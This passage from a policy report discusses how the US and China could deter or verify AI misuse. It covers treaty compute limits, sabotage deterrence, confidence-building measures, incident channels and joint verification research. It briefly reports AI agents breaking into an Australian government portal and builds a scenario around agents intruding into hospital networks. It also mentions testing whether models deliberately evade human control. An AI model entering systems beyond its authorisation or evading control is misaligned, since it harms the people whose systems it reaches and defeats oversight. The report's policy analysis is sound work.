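The MIRI draft sets much stricter limits than the earlier examples. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s must be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s could stay outside, but they would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

The Executive Council could respond to a violation by ordering more monitoring, making the state give up hardware or calling for sanctions. It could also recommend "protective actions", which might include disrupting the offender's AI projects. This range of responses would let the council match the penalty to the breach, whereas Plan A relies on a single, very large threat.

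The council's consensus rule undermines this against the two most important members, because either China or the United States could veto a finding against itself. The draft also allows for chips that the council could switch off remotely, but under the same rule both governments would have to agree to do so, while in Plan A either could act alone.

Scher and colleagues partly answer this by having the United States and China each run its own verification effort, with access to everything the treaty's technical body learns. They also accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks necessary for its own security. A victim could therefore have good evidence and act on it without the council. But it would have to choose among resumed development, sanctions and sabotage, much as it would without a treaty.

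### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a deterrent that doesn't require an agreement. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might secretly corrupt a training run or, at the extreme, bomb a data centre. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and claims that the leading AI powers are already in this position, because data centres are relatively easy to attack. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi considers Plan A's threat to destroy data centres a version of this idea.

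A sabotage campaign could easily start a war. A state that finds an intruder in its data centre may not know whether the attack will stop there, and bombing a site on a nuclear power's territory would be extremely dangerous. Past attacks are only a limited guide. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges without causing a war, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret nuclear programme.

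States would also struggle to know when to act. Satellites can't show how capable a model in a data centre is, or whether a new algorithm has put a rival months ahead. A state that waits for certainty may act too late, but one that doesn't wait risks attacking a commercial product. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list watching rival projects and defining thresholds for escalation among the "wicked problems", which have no purely technical solution.

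*Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, suggests that governments communicate in advance how they would escalate, keep data centres far from cities and make them more transparent. These measures would reduce the danger of escalation, but governments would have to cooperate and share evidence to carry them out. Sabotage is therefore less of a substitute for an agreement than it first appears.

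| Response | Who can start it | How soon it takes effect | Likely cost to the state that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming development | The victim alone | Months or years | A more dangerous race |
| Sanctions and chip cut-offs | The victim, preferably with allies | Months or years | Lost trade and retaliation |
| Halting chips under Plan A | Either government | Almost at once, if the mechanism works | A halt to its own chips, or their destruction |
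| Council penalties in the MIRI draft | Both governments together | About a week at the earliest | Depends on the penalty |
| Sabotage | The victim alone | Hours to months | Retaliation, perhaps war |

### Would these penalties deter covert misuse?

For covert misuse, d in the inspection game is the product of several probabilities. Suppose a victim has a 60 per cent chance of noticing an operation, a one-in-three chance of proving which government ordered it, and a 50 per cent chance of persuading its allies to respond. The chance of punishment is then 10 per cent, which is too low to deter the state in the first example, even though the victim notices most operations.

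Most of the penalties are also out of proportion to covert misuse. A government is unlikely to halt a rival's entire AI industry, or bomb a data centre, over a network of fake accounts, and the rival knows this. Resuming large training runs in response would not protect voters or banks. Sanctions fit better because a government can aim them at the agency, company or officials responsible. Narrow sabotage may also fit. For example, the US military reportedly cut off internet access for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation, on the day of the 2018 midterm elections.

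Automatic penalties would be especially risky when attribution is weak. A third country that wanted to turn the United States and China against each other could run a campaign that appeared to come from one of them. Screening AI records would not quickly show who was responsible, because most alarms would be false.

Proof may also come after the harm. Penalties can't undo a financial panic or bring back the victims of an outbreak, and the leaders who ordered the attack may have left office. Late exposure can still deter a state that plans many operations, but it offers little protection against a single biological attack. If each operation has an independent 10 per cent chance of leading to punishment, a state that runs ten has a 65 per cent chance of being punished at least once.

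Fujimoto and Benz point out that a state can also deter an attacker by showing that the attack is unlikely to achieve its objectives. This reduces G instead of raising L. If platforms remove fake accounts quickly, banks can restore their records and hospitals can contain an outbreak, a state gains less by cheating. With L at 5, reducing G from 10 to 2 lowers the chance of detection needed for deterrence from 67 per cent to 29 per cent.

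## What can rivals agree before strong verification exists?

Since 2024, the United States and China have made statements of principle on AI and promised to talk, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They have not agreed to any AI inspections, limits or penalties. The commitments they have made do not need the registers, network taps or proof systems that a stronger agreement would require.

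### The record since 2024

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. China's official summary included the same point. The promise required little change from the United States, because its 2022 nuclear policy already required a human "in the loop" for such decisions. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on the promise with official talks about other military uses of AI.

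Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said afterwards that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China presented this as a formal result of the summit, but the United States had not issued a parallel statement when Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* appeared.

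The two governments' accounts matched much more closely after Xi's visit to Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, a further exchange in November and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the same measures but called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The two militaries separately planned a memorandum on crisis communication.

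The accounts diverged again after the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article doesn't mention military decisions or a joint promise about them. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes. Elsewhere in the interview, he spoke only of "major" military operations. A drone that chose its own target would break a promise covering all military decisions, but perhaps not one limited to major operations. TechRadar notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will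 work.

Trump's remarks were no clearer. On the day of the meeting he rejected global AI regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what the guardrails would cover or when negotiations would start.

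The exchange due in November has produced little that outsiders can see. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report, says the details of the incident channel were still unsettled on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Neither government appears to have published any results by early December. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session or treated the leaders' meeting as the exchange.

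Outsiders can check very little of this. They can see whether officials meet, and each government can call the other to see whether anyone answers. But neither government can see how the other's nuclear command system works. Even an inspector inside a command post might struggle to judge whether humans are in control, because an officer with ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation has only formal control.

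### How do confidence-building measures work?

A confidence-building measure lowers suspicion without proving compliance, often by explaining an event that might otherwise frighten a rival. In a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of long-range missile launches at least 24 hours in advance and to specify the launch and impact areas. Both had satellites that could detect launches, so each could check the other's notices and would probably spot an unannounced launch.

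Two governments could give similar notice of large AI training runs. A notice might include the site, the start date, the number of chips and the expected number of operations. In the earlier example of a 29-day run on 100,000 chips, the rival could watch the named site for the heat from 150 megawatts. But it might miss an unannounced run at a data centre that is always busy, so missing notices are much harder to detect for training runs than for missiles.

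Governments could also share methods for testing models. The Carnegie Endowment recommends that the United States and China compare ways of finding out whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. It suggests using official talks for this and unofficial "Track II" meetings between non-government experts for less sensitive topics. Laboratories in both countries could safely begin by running the same test on the same open-weight model. If one measured a 20 per cent success rate and the other 60, they would know that their methods differed without either revealing anything about its secret models. They would have to choose the test carefully, because detailed questions about pathogens could help someone make a weapon.

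In a joint exercise, officials from both countries would rehearse a fictional incident using the real contact points. This could expose simple failures of communication, like one in January 1995. Norway had told Russia weeks earlier that it would launch a research rocket, but the message didn't reach Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. Officers brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike.

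### What would an incident notice look like?

In the earlier example of an American company's AI agents inside a Chinese hospital network, the company might discover the intrusion first. Such an intrusion is plausible because Veja reports that OpenAI's agents had already broken into an Australian government portal. The company could tell an American agency, which would decide whether to warn Beijing. But Lim and Kok point out that the plan for an incident channel does not involve the private sector, and without a legal duty to report, the company might keep quiet. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two governments would also need designated contacts, emergency procedures and agreed categories of incident.

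The American notice might read:

> On 7 June we learned that AI agents run by an American company had entered computers in your territory, probably on 5 June. We did not order this. We attach the network addresses the agents used, a hash of their activity logs, and a list of the systems we know they reached. The company will stop the agents at 09:00 UTC today, and we will report again within 24 hours.

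Chinese engineers could look for those addresses in the hospitals' own records, check when the intrusion began, and see whether the activity stopped at 09:00. If they later received the activity logs, they could use the hash to check whether anyone had altered them since the notice. These checks could confirm much of the notice, but not the claim that nobody in Washington ordered the intrusion, because a government that had ordered it could also supply the addresses and stop the agents at 09:00.

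The timing of the notice is better evidence of intent. Suppose Beijing initially thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. If the hospitals haven't noticed anything, an attacker has a strong reason to keep quiet. If an innocent government would report the intrusion 60 per cent of the time at that stage and a guilty one 5 per cent, an early notice raises the chance of an accident to about 92 per cent. But once the hospitals have complained, almost any government will deny responsibility. If an innocent government would do so 90 per cent of the time and a guilty one 80 per cent, the denial raises the chance only to about 53 per cent.

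An innocent government may still have reasons to stay silent. Reporting an incident could reveal a software flaw that its own hospitals also have, or show a rival how capable its models are. The company might face lawsuits, and the victim might never have noticed the incident. The Soviet government did not publicly acknowledge the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 until two days later, after monitors in Sweden had detected the radiation. A runaway AI agent leaves no comparable signal for other countries to measure.

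A state could also use the channel to deceive. It could pass off an attack as an accident, or report an invented incident to make a hospital shut down its computers. The receiving state could exploit a flaw described in a notice before anyone fixed it, or publish the notice as a confession. The two governments could agree that sending a notice is not an admission of legal responsibility, and they could count the reported accidents. If genuine accidents happen independently about once a year, the chance of five or more in one year is about 0.4 per cent, so a state could not repeat the excuse often without arousing suspicion.

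The channel is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that an AI notification system was easily achievable, but questioned whether the governments would use it effectively.

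### Which measures need no trust?

A measure can work between states that distrust each other if the state receiving information can check it independently, or loses little when the other side cheats. Otherwise the measure mainly signals goodwill.

| Measure | Does it work without trust? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the same open-weight model | Yes | Each side can repeat the other's test |
| Joint exercise | Yes, for testing the channel | Both sides learn whether messages reach the right people, but little about intentions |
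| Incident notice | Mostly | The receiver can check many details, and should keep its own defences anyway |
| Advance notice of a training run | Partly | The receiver can look for an announced run but may miss an unannounced one |
| Regular dialogue | It mainly signals goodwill | Officials can meet without revealing anything useful |
| Statement on human control | It only signals goodwill | A state can make it without changing anything |

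A statement on human control is therefore not a good reason for a government to relax its defences. It may still have some value, because officers who oppose handing decisions to machines can quote it in arguments within their own government.

Critics may object that such statements bind only the honest side. American lawyers and legislators might hold their government to a strict reading of "human control", while Beijing adopts a loose one. The two existing statements carry little risk of this, because American policy already calls for human judgement over the use of force. The objection would be much stronger against an unverified promise to stop training large models, because the side that kept it could fall behind.

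Critics also worry that talks could buy a rival time. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded after the May summit that strategic competition was unchanged and that future engagement would involve testing commitments. China does want relief from American chip controls. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said Beijing needed to stop the "spiral" of new restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, notes that the two countries' trade negotiators now coordinate most AI issues. It considers this channel stable but expects the talks to lean towards trade questions such as export controls. This creates a risk that one side will trade safety measures for commercial concessions.

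So far, the talks have not stopped Washington from tightening its chip controls. It announced new restrictions on 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Some Chinese observers, including Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, complain that the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). An incident channel avoids much of this problem because using it doesn't require either country to slow its development or share its chips.

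### Developing verification together

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a research organisation, published a paper by twelve American, Chinese and European authors on verification. Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspections and staff interviews seem to fit the first, cryptographic proofs the second, and network taps or chip features the third.

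The paper also considers how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. If American engineers designed a network tap alone, Chinese officials might suspect a hidden function, and American officials might suspect the same of a Chinese design. Engineers from both sides could instead build a simple version together, let each team try to defeat it, and test it on open-weight models in a data centre with no sensitive customers. Shih and colleagues stress that the available methods vary in maturity and that finding acceptable arrangements will require work with public authorities and companies. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, also consider verification research suitable for cooperation between rivals.

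The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with nuclear tests. In 1986 American scientists from a private organisation set up seismic instruments near a Soviet test site, by agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In 1988 each government measured one explosion at the other's test site to compare their methods. Their 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests took effect in 1990 with new verification rules. The experiments don't fully explain this, because relations had also improved, but they let specialists settle technical arguments before the treaty depended on the answers.

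Starting work on verification early could save years. If checks on data-centre computations take about five years to develop, as Harack and colleagues estimate, governments that waited for a crisis in 2029 before starting might not have the tools until 2034. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argues that efforts to control AI lack time more than anything else. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by amodo, reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing AI development. Amodo argues that such tools would let the US and China slow down without naive trust, though it has an interest in that conclusion because it works on this kind of equipment.

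Joint research has a drawback too, because a state that helps design a monitoring device learns its weaknesses. But an inspected state would have to examine any device before letting it into a data centre, so a design that works only while secret would be of little use in an agreement anyway.
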